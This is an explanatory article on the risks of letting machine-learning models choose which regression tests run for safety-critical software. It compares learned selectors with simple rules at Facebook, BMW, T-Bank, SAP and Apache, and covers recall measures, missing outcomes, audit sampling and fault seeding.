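# Risks of letting machine learning decide which safety tests get run

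## What does it mean for a model to decide which safety tests are run?

Regression testing means rerunning a program's existing tests after a change to check that what worked before still works. Large software projects accumulate thousands of these tests, often too many to run after every change, and some companies now let a machine-learning model choose which ones to run. Related models help decide which stretches of railway track a person still inspects, and whether an AI system's answer counts as a failure in a safety test. Using models this way saves time, but a fault can go undetected if a model mistakenly leaves out the test that would have exposed it.

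In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a developer changes forty lines of a car's emergency braking software, in the part that combines the radar and camera readings. The company has a thousand tests but can run only two hundred of them overnight. A model scores every test by how likely it is to fail after this change, and the company runs the two hundred with the highest scores. All two hundred pass. The company hasn't run the other eight hundred and knows only that the model rated them less likely to fail.

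The model in this story is a *selector*, the eight hundred tests that did not run are *skipped tests*, and running all thousand regardless of the selector's scores would be a *full run*. Suppose a full run would have produced five failures, and the selector had picked four of those five tests. Its *test recall*, the share of failing tests it chose to run, would be 80%. Engineers also measure *change recall*, the share of faulty code changes for which at least one failing test ran, because one failure is usually enough to make a developer look again. The selector would have caught this change by that measure. Because a selector can have a mediocre test recall and a high change recall, readers need to know which one a claim about "faults caught" is based on.

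A company can sometimes run all its tests, but a full run can take a long time. The industrial partners in *Optimization of Automated and Manual Software Tests* (Haas and Nömmer, 2024) needed a working week on average for one pass through their automated tests, and five person-months for the manual ones. *Regression Test Selection* (Gligoric, 2015) cites Google's experience that the number of changes per day and the testing time per change both grew linearly, so total daily testing time grew quadratically.

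Tests on physical equipment are slower still, because devices have to reboot and send real traffic to one another. At Westermo, a Swedish maker of rugged network equipment, Strandberg, Sundmark and colleagues, in *Experience Report*, measured averages of roughly 1.6 to 2.5 minutes per test on three test systems, with the slowest test taking 37 minutes. At two minutes each, 200 tests take just under seven hours, enough to fill a night, and 1,000 tests take about 33 hours. Das and Gary (2025), in *Formalizing Regression Testing for Agile and Continuous Integration Environments*, call the time available for testing the regression test window, and treat the full run as the special case where the window is unlimited.

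### Four decisions

Engineers can let a model decide what order to run tests in, which tests to skip, when to stop testing, and how to interpret a result. Published work often doesn't distinguish between these decisions, even though each can hide different problems.

*Test prioritisation* means ordering tests so that those likely to reveal faults run first. If all thousand braking tests finish, the order affects only when each result arrives. But on a night too short to run them all, the order also determines which tests run. Yoo and Harman, in *Regression Testing Minimisation, Selection and Prioritisation*, define the ordering problem on the assumption that testing may end at some arbitrary point, and they observe that taking the first *n* tests of an ordered list is one way of selecting *n* tests.

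Some features at Westermo were undertested, though nobody had chosen to neglect them and no model selected the tests. The test suites ran in alphabetical order, and as they grew they no longer finished before the working day began at eight. Staff sometimes stopped them by hand, so tests of features late in the alphabet were skipped more often than the rest. Engineers also took some tests out of the nightly suites, meaning to put them back at weekends, but often ignored them for months, and some faults went undetected as a result. Strandberg and colleagues describe the remedy as a set of weighted rules, not a trained model. One of the rules raises the priority of any test that has not run recently.

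Their account also shows that test order can matter even when every test runs. When engineers rearranged the suites by hand, they saw failures that nobody had seen before, because some tests had not cleaned up properly. A full run that always follows the same order can leave such faults hidden.

In *test selection*, the model picks a subset of the tests and the machines run only those. The skipped tests have no results, which is easy to miss on a summary screen. "200 of 200 passed" looks much like "1,000 of 1,000 passed", and a manager who sees only the colour green cannot tell the two apart.

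Suppose the braking company lets the model end the session early, once the chance of a further failure looks small enough, and it halts the machines after 120 passes. This rule hides failures far down the list, where the same model put them because it scored them as improbable. A wrong score can therefore both place a dangerous test too late and justify never running it. Strandberg (2021), in *Automated System-Level Software Testing of Industrial Networked Embedded Systems*, reports that at Westermo two thirds of the failing tests fell in the first third of the suites after the new ordering. That is a gain, but a team that stopped after the first third would still miss the remaining third of the failing tests. The count can also include only tests that ran, and Strandberg concedes that nobody outside the company can easily check it.

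If a model decides whether a failure is real, running every test does not protect against its mistakes. Many failures are false alarms from *flaky tests*, which pass and fail on the same code for reasons unrelated to a fault, such as a slow network, a random number or a date. *Predictive Test Optimization Without Historical Failure Data* (Jungwirth, Nömmer and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of up to 84% for the share of pass-to-fail switches at Google that came from flaky tests. It also reports that over 90% of 1,065 failures in JabRef, an open-source reference manager, were flaky. A model that separates real failures from flaky ones could therefore be right most of the time and still hide faults. In JabRef, a rule that dismissed every failure would be right more than 90% of the time, but it would hide every fault the tests had found. When the system under test is itself an AI model, the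 verdict often comes from a *grader*, another model that judges whether an output or behaviour passes.

### Safe selection and learned selection

Rothermel and Harrold (1996), in *Analyzing Regression Test Selection Techniques*, describe a way to skip tests with a guarantee that nothing is lost. Ideally, one would find the tests that make the changed program fail, but no general procedure can identify them in advance. Nor can any procedure identify exactly the tests whose output differs between the old and new programs. Rothermel and Harrold therefore select a larger group, made up of every test that executes new or altered code or that used to execute code since deleted.

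Choosing that whole group leaves out no failing test if three conditions hold. The old program must have passed all its tests, engineers must be able to recognise tests that the new specification has made obsolete, and everything besides the code that might affect the output must be the same as when the tests last ran. A test that never touches the change must then give the same output as before, and that output was correct.

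Rothermel and Harrold call a technique *safe* if, for every program, modified version and set of tests, it selects every test whose output the change would alter. Their follow-up paper, *A Safe, Efficient Regression Test Selection Technique*, turns the idea into an algorithm. The algorithm draws a graph of the possible paths through the original program and another for the modified version. It follows the two graphs in step from the beginning and, wherever they first differ, selects all the tests known to have run through that point.

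Safe selection protects only against missing faults that the existing tests could have found. If none of the thousand braking tests covers driving into low sun, a safe selection from them will not cover it either. The conditions that safe selection depends on can also fail. Rothermel and Harrold give the example of moving a program to a computer with less memory, where it may break on tests that never run the altered code. Timing, chance and interaction with the outside world cause similar difficulty, and all three are common in a car's braking system.

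Safe selection must also run every test the guarantee requires, however many that is. Gligoric built a safe tool that records which files each test depends on and skips a test if none of those files has changed. Over 615 versions of 32 open-source projects, it cut testing time by 32% on average, but the braking company needs a cut of 80%. The company might also be unable to record what each test depends on. Strandberg and colleagues could not usefully trace which code a test exercised on Westermo's devices, because the tracing would have disturbed the behaviour under test.

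A learned selector can fit any time budget. It scores each test on features such as how often the test has failed and how closely its name resembles those of the changed files, and engineers run the highest-scoring tests that fit in the available time. Facebook built a selector of this kind for its own code. Instead of the guarantee, engineers get a statistical estimate, for instance that the selector picked 95% of the failing tests on last year's changes. This is an average over past changes, and it applies to a new change only to the extent that the new change resembles them. A single accuracy figure can also be misleading because it combines two kinds of error with very different consequences. *Regression Test Selection for Updated Capability Modules in Compositional ML Systems* (2026) notes that a missed regression releases a silent fault, while a needless test only wastes time.

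The case for learned selectors is strongest when they are compared with what they replace. Our braking company would not have run all thousand tests that night, so the fair comparison is with another way of choosing two hundred. If the change breaks exactly one test, a random two hundred will include it one time in five. In Gligoric's field study, 74% of the time developers choosing by hand left out tests that the change could affect. Jungwirth and colleagues tried several methods on BMW's autonomous-driving software, which has 6,091 tests and received about 34,000 changes over 90 days. They scored each method from 0 to 1 by how early it placed the failing tests. Random order scored 0.51, running recently failed tests first scored 0.76, and a model trained on past failures scored 0.96, which puts a failing test roughly 4% of the way down the list. Developers who learn of a fault that early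 still remember the change and have more of the day left to repair it.

This argument is much weaker when a company could afford to run all thousand tests but uses a selector to save money. The alternative is then the full run, which would have caught any failure the selector misses by skipping a test.

### Rare faults and severe faults

In safety work, the faults people most want to catch have the fewest recorded cases, whereas in most software a missed fault means an annoyed customer and a correction the following week. Aviation rules are explicit about how rare the worst failures should be. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulation *14 C.F.R. § 25.4* (2024) defines an "extremely improbable" failure as one that nobody anticipates during the total operational life of all airplanes of a given type. FAA guidance in *AC 25.1309-1A* (1988) asks applicants to show that the more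 severe a failure is, the less probable it is. The International Federation of Airworthiness gives figures from European rules for certain vertical take-off aircraft of one in a thousand flight hours for minor failures and one in a billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years, for catastrophic ones.

If designers succeed in this, almost all recorded failures in service will be minor. A selector that learns from past failures faces a similar imbalance, though the parallel is loose because test failures during development are far more common than failures in flight. Jungwirth and colleagues found that 39% of the failing tests across their three projects had no recorded earlier failure. To address this, they trained a second model on which tests developers had edited together with which code. Where it beat the failure-trained model, 66% of the tests involved had never failed before. So a selector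 need not depend on past failures alone, though it still needs some history to learn from.

Better prediction of failures does not solve the separate problem of severity. Suppose one braking test checks the wording of a dashboard message and fails after one change in 50, while another checks that the brakes respond when radar and camera disagree and fails after one change in 20,000. A selector that ranks tests by probability of failure puts the message test first, because it is 400 times as likely to fail. Ranking by probability multiplied by harm puts the brake test first if its fault is more than 400 times as harmful, which it surely is. But someone has to supply the harm figure, because records of passes and failures don't contain it. The probability is also hard to estimate, since 34,000 changes, the number in BMW's project, would yield only one or two failures of the brake test. Jungwirth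 and colleagues, following earlier research, count every failing test as equally severe. *Regression Test Selection for Updated Capability Modules in Compositional ML Systems* (2026) describes misses and needless tests as having unequal consequences, but misses also differ in severity from one another, and the usual scores leave this out.

The first of two larger worries is that the evidence of safety comes to depend on the model. The braking company's record of failures will contain only failures of tests that its selector chose. If the selector has a *blind spot*, a class of faults that it systematically misses, the record will omit that class too, and the next version of the selector will learn from that record. The company also cannot treat the failure rate on the chosen tests as its overall failure rate. *Evaluating More with Less* (2026), which applies test selection to AI agents, found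 that picking difficult tasks exposed nearly twice as many failures as picking at random (a median of 53.0 against 27.4 on one set of programming tasks) but did not help to estimate the agents' success rate over the full set.

The other worry is that misses at successive stages may share a cause. Suppose the company adds a second model to review the skipped tests and reinstate any that seem dangerous to skip, and that each model misses 5% of faults. If the misses are independent, both models will miss the same fault 0.25% of the time. But if both models learned from the same history and miss the kinds of fault it lacks, that rate could stay close to 5%.

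## How does a test-selecting model work, and how well does it perform?

Facebook published the design of its selector in 2018, and later selectors at BMW and the Russian bank T-Bank use features taken from it. According to *Predictive Test Selection* (Machalica, Samylkin and colleagues, 2018), the company kept all its source code in a single repository. Each week developers submitted tens of thousands of changes to the mobile code, and each change could affect around ten thousand tests.

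Facebook's build system already recorded which code each test depended on, directly or through other code, and the company ran every test that depended on a changed file. This method resembles Rothermel and Harrold's safe selection and, like it, produces a very long list of tests. Almost 99.9% of the tests on Facebook's list passed. The learned selector shortens that list.

### From a code change to a list of tests

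For each pairing of a change with a test, Facebook's selector receives a set of facts, called *features*, rather than the changed code or the test itself. Some features describe the change, such as the types of file it touches and how often developers edited those files over the past 3, 14 and 56 days. Others describe the test, including how often it failed over the past 7, 14, 28 and 56 days, which project it belongs to, and how many separate checks it contains. Another feature is the number of dependency links from the test to the nearest changed file.

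In the braking example, a row might record that the changed file is written in C++ and was edited nine times in the past two weeks, that the test failed in 2% of its runs this month, and that the file and the test are two links apart.

Machalica and colleagues checked each feature by training the model with and without it. Without the failure rates, the model had to run about 37% more tests to find 90% of the failing ones, and without the distance, about 23% more. Four other features, including the number of people who had worked on the files, worsened the results on at least one measure, so Facebook left them out.

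The training data are three months of such rows, each marked with whether the test failed. A method called *gradient boosting* uses these rows to build a series of decision trees, which are branching sets of questions. For example, one question might be whether the test failed in the past week and, if so, the next might be whether the changed file lies within three links of the test. Each branch ends in a number. The first tree gives a rough prediction, and each later tree corrects some of the error left by the earlier ones. The trees' combined output is a score between 0 and 1 for each test that estimates its chance of failing.

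Facebook then runs a test if its score exceeds a threshold, or if it is among a fixed number of top-scoring tests for that change. Both rules take tests from the top of the same ranked list, so the rule that selects more tests determines how many run. Suppose the braking company sets the threshold at 0.05 and the fixed number at 50. If 120 tests score above 0.05 after a risky change, all 120 run. If only three do after a small tidy-up, the top 50 still run.

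The threshold mainly determines how many individual failures the selector finds, and the fixed number determines how often a faulty change passes every selected test. In Facebook's data, the two highest-scoring tests were enough to expose 70% of faulty changes, but exposing 99.9% took the top 230.

Code and tests keep changing, so Facebook trains a new model every week. It keeps the latest week of test results out of the training data and uses them to check the new model. If the new model meets preset targets, for example finding 90% of failing tests while running fewer than 30% of the tests that depend on the changed code, it automatically replaces the old one. Otherwise, the system alerts an engineer.

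### What the recall figures measure

For a code change *d*, let S(*d*) be the tests the selector chose, F(*d*) the tests that would fail in a full run, and D(*d*) all the tests that depend on the changed files. Vertical bars count the tests in a set, ∩ picks out the tests that two sets share, and Σ adds up over all the changes. Facebook's three measures are then:

Test recall = Σ |S(*d*) ∩ F(*d*)| ÷ Σ |F(*d*)|

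Change recall = (number of changes where S(*d*) ∩ F(*d*) is not empty) ÷ (number of changes where F(*d*) is not empty)

Selection rate = Σ |S(*d*)| ÷ Σ |D(*d*)|

Test recall pools the failures from all changes, so missing a fault that only one test can detect barely lowers it, however dangerous the fault is. Suppose the braking company makes three faulty changes. The first breaks 18 tests, and the selector picks all 18. The second breaks one test, which the selector picks, and the third breaks one test, which it skips. Test recall is 19 out of 20, or 95%, but change recall is two out of three, or 67%.

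Facebook set its two cut-offs to keep test recall above 95% and change recall above 99.9%, estimating both from hidden full runs on a sample of changes. At those settings, the selection rate was under a third. Test runs fell to a third of what dependency-based selection had needed, and the number of machines fell by half.

These results are strong, but as with safe selection, they cover only faults that the existing tests can find. Facebook could tolerate some missed faults at this stage because it ran every test on the shared code a few hours later.

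Recall also depends on how many tests a company is willing to run. *Targeted Test Selection Approach in Continuous Integration* (Plyusnin, Antonov and colleagues, 2025) presents a selector built for the user-interface tests of a mobile app at T-Bank. A full run takes 202 minutes, so the bank does it at night, on all of the day's changes together. During the day, the selector picks tests for each change. Like Facebook's selector, it uses gradient-boosted trees. They are trained on two months of nightly results and retrained every two weeks. The selector has no dependency graph and instead measures how far apart the test and the changed files are in the folder structure.

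The paper's abstract reports that the selector found 95% of the failing tests in about 36 minutes by running 15% of all tests. But the live system runs at most 50 tests per change, or 0.8% of the total, which takes about seven minutes and finds 26% of the failing tests. That is about 30 times as many as a random 0.8% would find, and more than the bank's previous tool found, which was 21% while running 43% of the tests. However, roughly three quarters of the failing tests go unnoticed until the nightly run, and a developer can merge the change before then.

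Trials on past data had given a higher figure for the same 50 tests, 47% or 60% by two counts. Plyusnin and colleagues do not explain the gap. One possible reason is that the live system also drops tests outside the parts of the code nearest the change, which they concede can exclude tests that would fail.

One accuracy figure from their trials is misleading. Because fewer than 1% of the recorded test results were failures, picking 50 tests at random was 99% accurate, yet it found less than 0.1% of the failing tests.

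Test selection reduces running time by less than it reduces the number of tests. At T-Bank, running 0.8% of the tests took about 3.4% of the time of a full run. The machines still had to compile the code around each selected test, and they reran failing tests to confirm the failures.

Studies differ on how much a selector's performance depends on information about the change itself. At T-Bank, dropping the features that describe the changed files made little difference, because the model relied mostly on past failures. In *Commit-Aware Learning-Based Test Case Prioritization for Continuous Integration*, Abbondante and Canfora (2026) found the opposite on four open-source Java projects. Without features of the change, their gradient-boosted model's F1 score fell from about 0.9 to below 0.04. F1 combines recall with the share of predicted failures that were real. They had trained the model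 on other projects, which may explain the difference, since one project's past failures are a poor guide to another's. Four projects are too few for a firm conclusion.

### How researchers score an order

When all the tests will run and only their order is at stake, recall is always 100% and researchers need another measure. The usual one is the *average percentage of faults detected*, or APFD. For *n* tests and *m* faults, where TF₁ is the position in the list of the first test that reveals fault 1, TF₂ the position for fault 2, and so on:

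APFD = 1 − (TF₁ + TF₂ + … + TFₘ) ÷ (*nm*) + 1 ÷ (2*n*)

If there are ten tests and two faults, one found by the first test and the other by the third, the positions add up to 4 and *nm* is 20, so the score is 1 − 0.20 + 0.05 = 0.85. This means that the faults appear, on average, about 15% of the way down the list. Random order scores about 0.5 on average, and a perfect order scores close to 1.

The formula adds up positions regardless of what each fault does. Suppose the first test reveals a misspelt dashboard message and the third reveals that the brakes do not respond. If the two tests swap places, the score is still 0.85.

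With more tests, a selector can score well even when it puts the most important test last. If the braking company's 1,000 tests can detect ten faults, and the selector puts the tests for nine trivial faults first and the test for the brake fault last, the score is 0.896. That would look respectable in any of the studies below, but on a night with time for only 200 tests, the brake test would not run.

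APFD also treats every test as equally long, so an order can score higher even when its failures appear later on average. Suppose one of ten tests takes 55 minutes and the other nine take five minutes each, and that the long test and one short test will fail. Running the long test first and the failing short test third scores 0.85, and the failures appear after 55 and 65 minutes, an average of 60. Running the failing short test first and the long test last scores only 0.50, but the failures appear after 5 and 100 minutes, an average of 52.5. A variant called APFDc corrects for this by counting running time instead of positions.

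### Learned models against simple rules

Some of the best evidence for learned models comes from SAP HANA, a database system with more than 36 million lines of code. In *Evaluating Machine Learning-Based Test Case Prioritization in the Real World*, Son, An and colleagues tried 37 methods on eight months of SAP HANA test results from 2023. They used the 662 test sessions that had failures, which averaged 5.7 failures each. Twenty-eight of the methods used reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good orderings. Four learned from labelled examples, as Facebook's model does, and five were simple sorting rules.

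A gradient-boosted model did best, with an average APFD of 0.815. The best reinforcement-learning model scored 0.750, and the best simple rule, which ran the longest tests first, scored 0.747. Training a model did not guarantee a good order. A random forest, which averages many separate decision trees, scored 0.459, slightly worse than chance. Son and colleagues retrained the gradient-boosted model from scratch before every session, and each retraining took about a second.

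A rule that ranked tests by how much of the changed code they execute was better than the model at finding the *first* failure quickly. On an average that weights early finds heavily, the first failure came at about the fifth test under the rule and about the eighth under the model. A team that needs only one failure to stop a faulty change might therefore prefer the rule.

Simple rules have done better in research on open-source software. *Revisiting Test-Case Prioritization on Long-Running Test Suites* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared 59 methods on ten Apache Software Foundation projects, whose test runs last 6.5 hours on average. The best methods prioritized quick tests that had recently failed. Learned models were among the better methods when they had every available feature, but they did not beat this rule.

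Reale, di Nitto and colleagues (2026), in *DANTE*, took nine of the same projects and developed a more elaborate rule, also called DANTE, that needs no training. It ranks each test by the formula

V × *f* ÷ *t*

where *f* is the number of times the test failed in recent builds (versions of the software assembled for testing) and *t* is its running time. V is a value that combines the test's history with its relevance to the change. The history part adds the test's overall failure rate to its "stickiness", meaning how likely it is to fail now if it failed at least once in the last few builds. The relevance part measures how closely the wording of the test's code resembles that of the changed code. If two tests have the same V, one that failed four times and takes two minutes ranks 20 times higher than one that failed once and takes ten minutes.

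DANTE had a median APFDc, the score based on running time, of 0.87, compared with 0.82 for a simpler rule that favours quick tests with many past failures and 0.80 for a gradient-boosted model. Reale and colleagues found a significant difference between DANTE and the gradient-boosted model across all nine projects combined, but no significant difference in seven of the nine individually. DANTE's clearest advantage was on Kafka, a data-streaming system that supplies about 60% of the builds.

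They also tested DANTE as a selector, with time for only 2% to 30% of a full run. DANTE found significantly more failing tests than the model in six of the nine projects, though the overall difference was small. This suggests that DANTE is at least as good as a learned model, but it is weaker evidence that DANTE is clearly better.

### Why the studies disagree

Learned models did better than simple rules in the SAP HANA result, but worse in the Apache results. Retraining doesn't seem to explain the difference. Cheng and colleagues trained their models only once, on the oldest 75% of the data, so the models may have gone stale. But Reale and colleagues retrained theirs for every build, just as the SAP researchers did for every session, and the learned model still did slightly worse than the simpler rule. They also put the training data in strict date order, because some of the training data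 in the earlier study's files came from later builds than the ones being predicted.

The choice of simple rules matters more. Son and colleagues took the four features that mattered most to their model and sorted the tests by each one, from highest to lowest, then added a fifth rule that combined them. None of the five puts recently failed tests or quick tests first, and the strongest ran the slowest tests first. The SAP comparison therefore left out the rules that did best on the Apache projects.

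That rule could do well partly because the SAP study scored methods by APFD, which counts an hour-long test as one position in the list, the same as a one-second test. Running slow tests first therefore carries no penalty. The Apache result for DANTE uses a score that accounts for running time, which favors running quick tests first. Cheng and colleagues confirmed that the two scores can rank the same methods differently.

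The data also differ. At SAP, 85% of the tests failed at least once in eight months, so a model had examples of failure for most of them. A model has less to learn from on seven of the ten Apache projects, where three quarters of the tests that ever failed did so at most eight times in records covering one to three years.

Jungwirth and colleagues compared learned models with a rule that runs recently failed tests first. They used BMW's autonomous-driving software, Teamscale, a tool for checking code quality, and GitLab, a platform where developers store and test code. The model trained on past failures significantly outperformed the rule on all three. Scores in the table are comparable only within a row, because the Apache row is based on running time and the other rows are based on positions.

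| Software | Study | Model trained on failures | Best simple rule tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAP HANA | Son and colleagues | 0.815 | 0.747 (slowest tests first) |
| BMW | Jungwirth and colleagues | 0.96 | 0.83 (wording closest to the change) |
| Teamscale | Jungwirth and colleagues | 0.93 | 0.86 (wording closest to the change) |
| GitLab | Jungwirth and colleagues | 0.98 | 0.85 (recently failed tests first) |
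| Nine Apache projects | Reale and colleagues | 0.80 | 0.82 (quick tests with many failures first) |

The two sides therefore contradict each other less than their conclusions suggest. Learned models beat simple rules when the score is based on the tests' positions in the order and none of the rules puts quick tests first. This advantage disappears, at least on the Apache projects, when the score is based on running time and the rules favour quick tests. Nobody in these studies tried such rules at SAP or BMW, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from the data.

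Some of the models' lead may also come from tests that fail repeatedly. When Jungwirth and colleagues removed the failure-rate features from their model, its score on GitLab fell from 0.98 to 0.88, close to the simple rule's 0.85. At BMW, its score only fell from 0.96 to 0.95. They caution that using failure rates moves repeatedly failing tests to the front, which can inflate a method's score without helping to find new faults.

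### Tests that end up last

DANTE's formula gives a score of zero to any test that has not failed in recent builds, however relevant the test is to the change, because *f* is then zero and the other terms are multiplied by it. The test that checks whether the brakes respond when radar and camera disagree, which fails after one change in 20,000, would almost always be at the bottom of the list. Jungwirth and colleagues found that many failing tests have no earlier failure on record. An engineer can see this weakness by reading the formula and could reserve some time for tests that score zero, but a weakness spread across hundreds of decision trees is much harder to spot.

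Their second model is trained on tests and code that developers edited together. It ranks a test higher when a change resembles earlier edits that developers made along with that test. It uses no failure records, so flaky failures cannot affect its rankings. A team can start using it within a day, whereas at BMW and Teamscale the failure-trained model needed five weeks of cleaned-up test results to perform as well.

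This second model scored 0.91 at BMW, 0.88 on Teamscale and 0.86 on GitLab. It was significantly better than running recently failed tests first at BMW, but not on Teamscale or GitLab. Giving each test the higher of the two models' scores raised the result at BMW from 0.96 to 0.98.

But a model that learns from edits has little information about a test that nobody edits. For two changes at BMW, the model ordered the tests worse than chance. In both cases, the failing test covered a large part of the code, and no developer had edited that test during the study period.

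Developers also rarely edit BMW's acceptance tests after writing them, so that the tests stay in line with the safety requirements. These tests check requirements that the company's software, which Jungwirth and colleagues describe as safety-critical, must meet before it goes into cars. The researchers left them out of their main comparison, which found no statistically significant difference between the edit-trained and failure-trained models. Adding them raised the number of recorded failures from 613 to 1,425, and the edit-trained model then performed slightly but significantly worse than the failure-trained one. Because acceptance tests take longer, BMW more often runs them after a change has merged, so a change can enter the shared code before it has passed them.

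## How can anyone tell what the model missed?

Suppose four of the braking company's 200 selected tests fail. Test recall is four divided by the number of tests that would have failed in a full run, which the company doesn't know because the skipped tests have no results. Given the night's results, test recall could be anywhere from 0.5% (4 out of 804), if all 800 skipped tests would have failed, to 100%, if they all would have passed.

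Machalica and colleagues acknowledge that at Facebook, too, they could not have told from the selected tests alone whether the selector had missed anything. Other fields have the same problem. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) gives the example of bail, where a court learns whether a defendant returns for trial only if the judge releases that person. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes the core of the problem as having to evaluate a change to a decision system with data collected under that system.

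Lakkaraju and colleagues partly address this problem by comparing judges. A lenient judge releases some people whom a strict judge would jail, so the lenient judge's cases include outcomes that are missing from the strict judge's. A company whose teams skip different tests could make a similar comparison, but it would learn nothing about tests that every team skips. Statistical corrections for missing outcomes have the same limit, because they usually assume that every case has some chance of being observed. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) calls this assumption rarely reasonable when outcomes depend on human decisions. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives exact performance figures only under that assumption and a second one, that among cases with the same recorded features, the chance of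 observing an outcome doesn't depend on what the outcome is. Without these assumptions, it can give only a range.

Engineers have an option that courts mostly lack, which is to run a skipped test anyway and see what happens.

### Hidden full runs and a later stage

Facebook sampled close to a quarter of its code changes and ran every test that depended on the changed code, including those the selector would have skipped. It ran these tests at off-peak hours, on machines that would otherwise have been idle, and did not show developers the results. Machalica and colleagues used the results to train the selector and to estimate its recall.

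Facebook ran all tests on the shared code every few hours, and engineers could build a release only from a version that had passed this full run. Machalica and colleagues therefore present the selector as a way to make developers more productive, and they rely on the full run to keep faulty software from being released.

The later stage also caught faults unrelated to the selector. Facebook tested many changes in parallel, and two changes that each pass alone can fail when combined. These conflicts accounted for significantly more of the faults found at the later stage than the selector's omissions did.

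*Speculative Testing at Google with Transition Prediction* (Kondareddy, Azad and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar arrangement, in which a model picks tests for a quick run about every 20 minutes, while slower comprehensive runs still cover every test that recent changes could affect. The quick runs caught 85% of faulty changes with a quarter of the tests. A random quarter caught 56%, which is more than a quarter because when a change breaks several tests, running any one of them is enough to catch it. The median time to detect a fault fell from 107 minutes to 37. If the quick run misses a fault, the comprehensive run finds it later.

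Facebook's 99.9% change recall would offer less protection to a company with no later test stage. Suppose the braking company makes 20,000 changes a year, can run 200 tests on each, and introduces a fault in one change out of 20. Of the 1,000 faulty changes a year, one would pass every selected test at 99.9% change recall. At Facebook, that fault would surface within hours, but without a later stage it could end up in cars. Faults from colliding changes could also reach cars, and the 99.9% doesn't count them because it is measured on each change separately. If the company also gave up hidden full runs, it could not check whether the 99.9% still held after the next update to the selector or the code.

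Dropping the later stage, which runs all the tests, would save little money. At Facebook, testing individual changes used about ten times as many machine resources as that stage because it happened much more often.

Even when a later stage runs the skipped tests, some faults take longer to detect. Henderson, Azad and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Variants*, studied software that Google tests for two types of processor. A fixed rule, not a trained model, required regular runs to cover each test on only one processor type, and Google ran the remaining combinations before release. This saved about 25% of machine costs, but about four more faults a day took over 12 hours to detect. Tests at the late stage failed less than 0.1% of the time. A manager might see this low rate as a reason to abolish the stage, but the company knows the rate only because it runs the stage.

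Finding a failure late also makes its cause harder to identify. Mozilla's *Testing Firefox more efficiently with machine learning* (2020) gives the example of a test that passes after one change, does not run after the next, and fails after the third. Either of the last two changes could be responsible, and in practice there may be eight or more candidates. Mozilla's staff then run the skipped test on the earlier versions, which they call backfilling.

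### How large the audit must be

Facebook's hidden full runs are an *audit sample*, a random sample of cases that get a full run to measure what the selector misses. If the selector misses a share *p* of faulty changes, the chance that *n* randomly chosen faulty changes contain no miss is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

For *p* = 0.1%, this falls to 5% when *n* is about 3,000. A company that audits 3,000 faulty changes and finds no misses can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the selector misses fewer than 0.1%. If it finds one miss, it needs about 4,750 cases to say the same. When there are no misses, the rule of three gives the approximate upper limit as 3 divided by the number of cases.

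All 3,000 must be faulty changes, so if one change in 20 is faulty, the company has to do full runs on about 60,000. In the data that Jungwirth and colleagues used, BMW's autonomous-driving project had 457 failed test sessions in 90 days. Even if each came from a different faulty change and BMW had audited them all, reaching 3,000 would take over 19 months. The company would probably have retrained its selector many times by then, so the result would cover many versions of the selector. Ninety days without a miss would only show that the miss rate was below about 0.7%.

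Machalica and colleagues give no margin of error for their 99.9%. Kondareddy and colleagues at Google also had too few cases when they checked their training data, which depend on a program that verifies which change broke which test. They reviewed just over 250 of the program's results by hand and found two wrong, an accuracy of 99.2% with a margin of error of 3.3 percentage points. They estimate that they would have to check at least 5,000 results to measure the accuracy properly.

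A company can also audit individual skipped tests, which takes fewer resources than a full run. Suppose it runs a random 2% of skipped tests over a year, and three fail. Each had a one-in-50 chance of being sampled, so each represents 50 failures. This method, called *inverse-probability weighting*, gives an estimate of about 150 missed failures. If the selected tests found 1,000 failures over the same year, test recall was about 1,000 out of 1,150, or 87%.

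Three failures are too few for a precise estimate. The 95% interval runs from about 30 missed failures to about 440, so test recall could be anywhere from 70% to 97%. Even if no audited test had failed, the selector could have missed up to about 150 failures. The uncertainty is probably larger than this, because the calculation treats failures as independent, and one faulty change can break dozens of tests at once.

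Auditing individual tests is also a poor way to measure change recall. If an audit runs 2% of the skipped tests, it has a 45% chance of catching a faulty change that breaks 30 of them, but only a 2% chance of catching one that breaks a single skipped test. At Google, close to half of the faulty changes broke only one test. Facebook avoids this bias by sampling whole changes.

Google's model was better at catching changes that broke at least ten tests. Kondareddy and colleagues leave smaller breakages out of the training data because the records of what caused them are less reliable, and they argue that these breakages matter less. That is reasonable for most software, but the number of broken tests is a poor guide to danger, since a fault that stops a car's brakes from responding when radar and camera disagree might break only one test.

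That brake test fails after one change in 20,000, so at this company it would fail about once a year. A 2% sample of changes would include such a failure once in 50 years on average, and a 25% sample once in four years. The selector could skip the brake test every time and still have 99.9% change recall, because the brake fault is one of 1,000 faulty changes a year.

Regular full runs on the shared code work better than a sample here, because an unrepaired fault stays in the code until one of these runs exposes it. Engineers can then trace the change that caused the fault and check whether the selector had picked the test that exposed it. But this yields only one case a year. To show with 95% confidence that the selector catches at least 95% of brake faults, the company would need it to catch 59 in a row, which would take 59 years.

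### Planting faults

Engineers can get more cases by putting known faults into a copy of the code, which is called *fault seeding*. In *mutation testing*, a program does this automatically, making many copies called mutants, each with a small change such as a deleted line or "less than" replaced with "less than or equal to". Engineers normally use mutants to check whether a set of tests detects faults, but they can also use them to check whether a selector chooses the tests that detect those faults.

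The braking company could plant 60 faults in the code that combines radar and camera readings, and run the brake test to confirm that each one makes it fail. At two minutes each, the runs would take two hours. The company would then submit each altered version to the selector and check whether the brake test was among the 200 chosen. If the selector chose it all 60 times, then by the rule of three it probably misses fewer than 5% of such faults.

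The 60 cases may amount to far fewer independent tests. A selector like Facebook's uses features rather than the code itself, so 60 faults planted in one file on one day would get nearly identical scores and test the selector little more than a single fault would. The engineers would have to spread the faults over many files, dates and sizes of change, and make up plausible values for some features.

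Mutants are also simpler than many real faults. A developer who misunderstands a requirement may write code that is consistent across five files but wrong in all of them. Engineers can make the exercise more realistic by reintroducing past faults, but only those that somebody found. They can't plant a kind of fault that nobody has imagined, and planted faults don't show how often each kind occurs in practice. Fault seeding can expose a blind spot that would take decades to show up in an audit, but the audit is still needed to estimate how many real faults get past the selector.

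### When test results are unreliable

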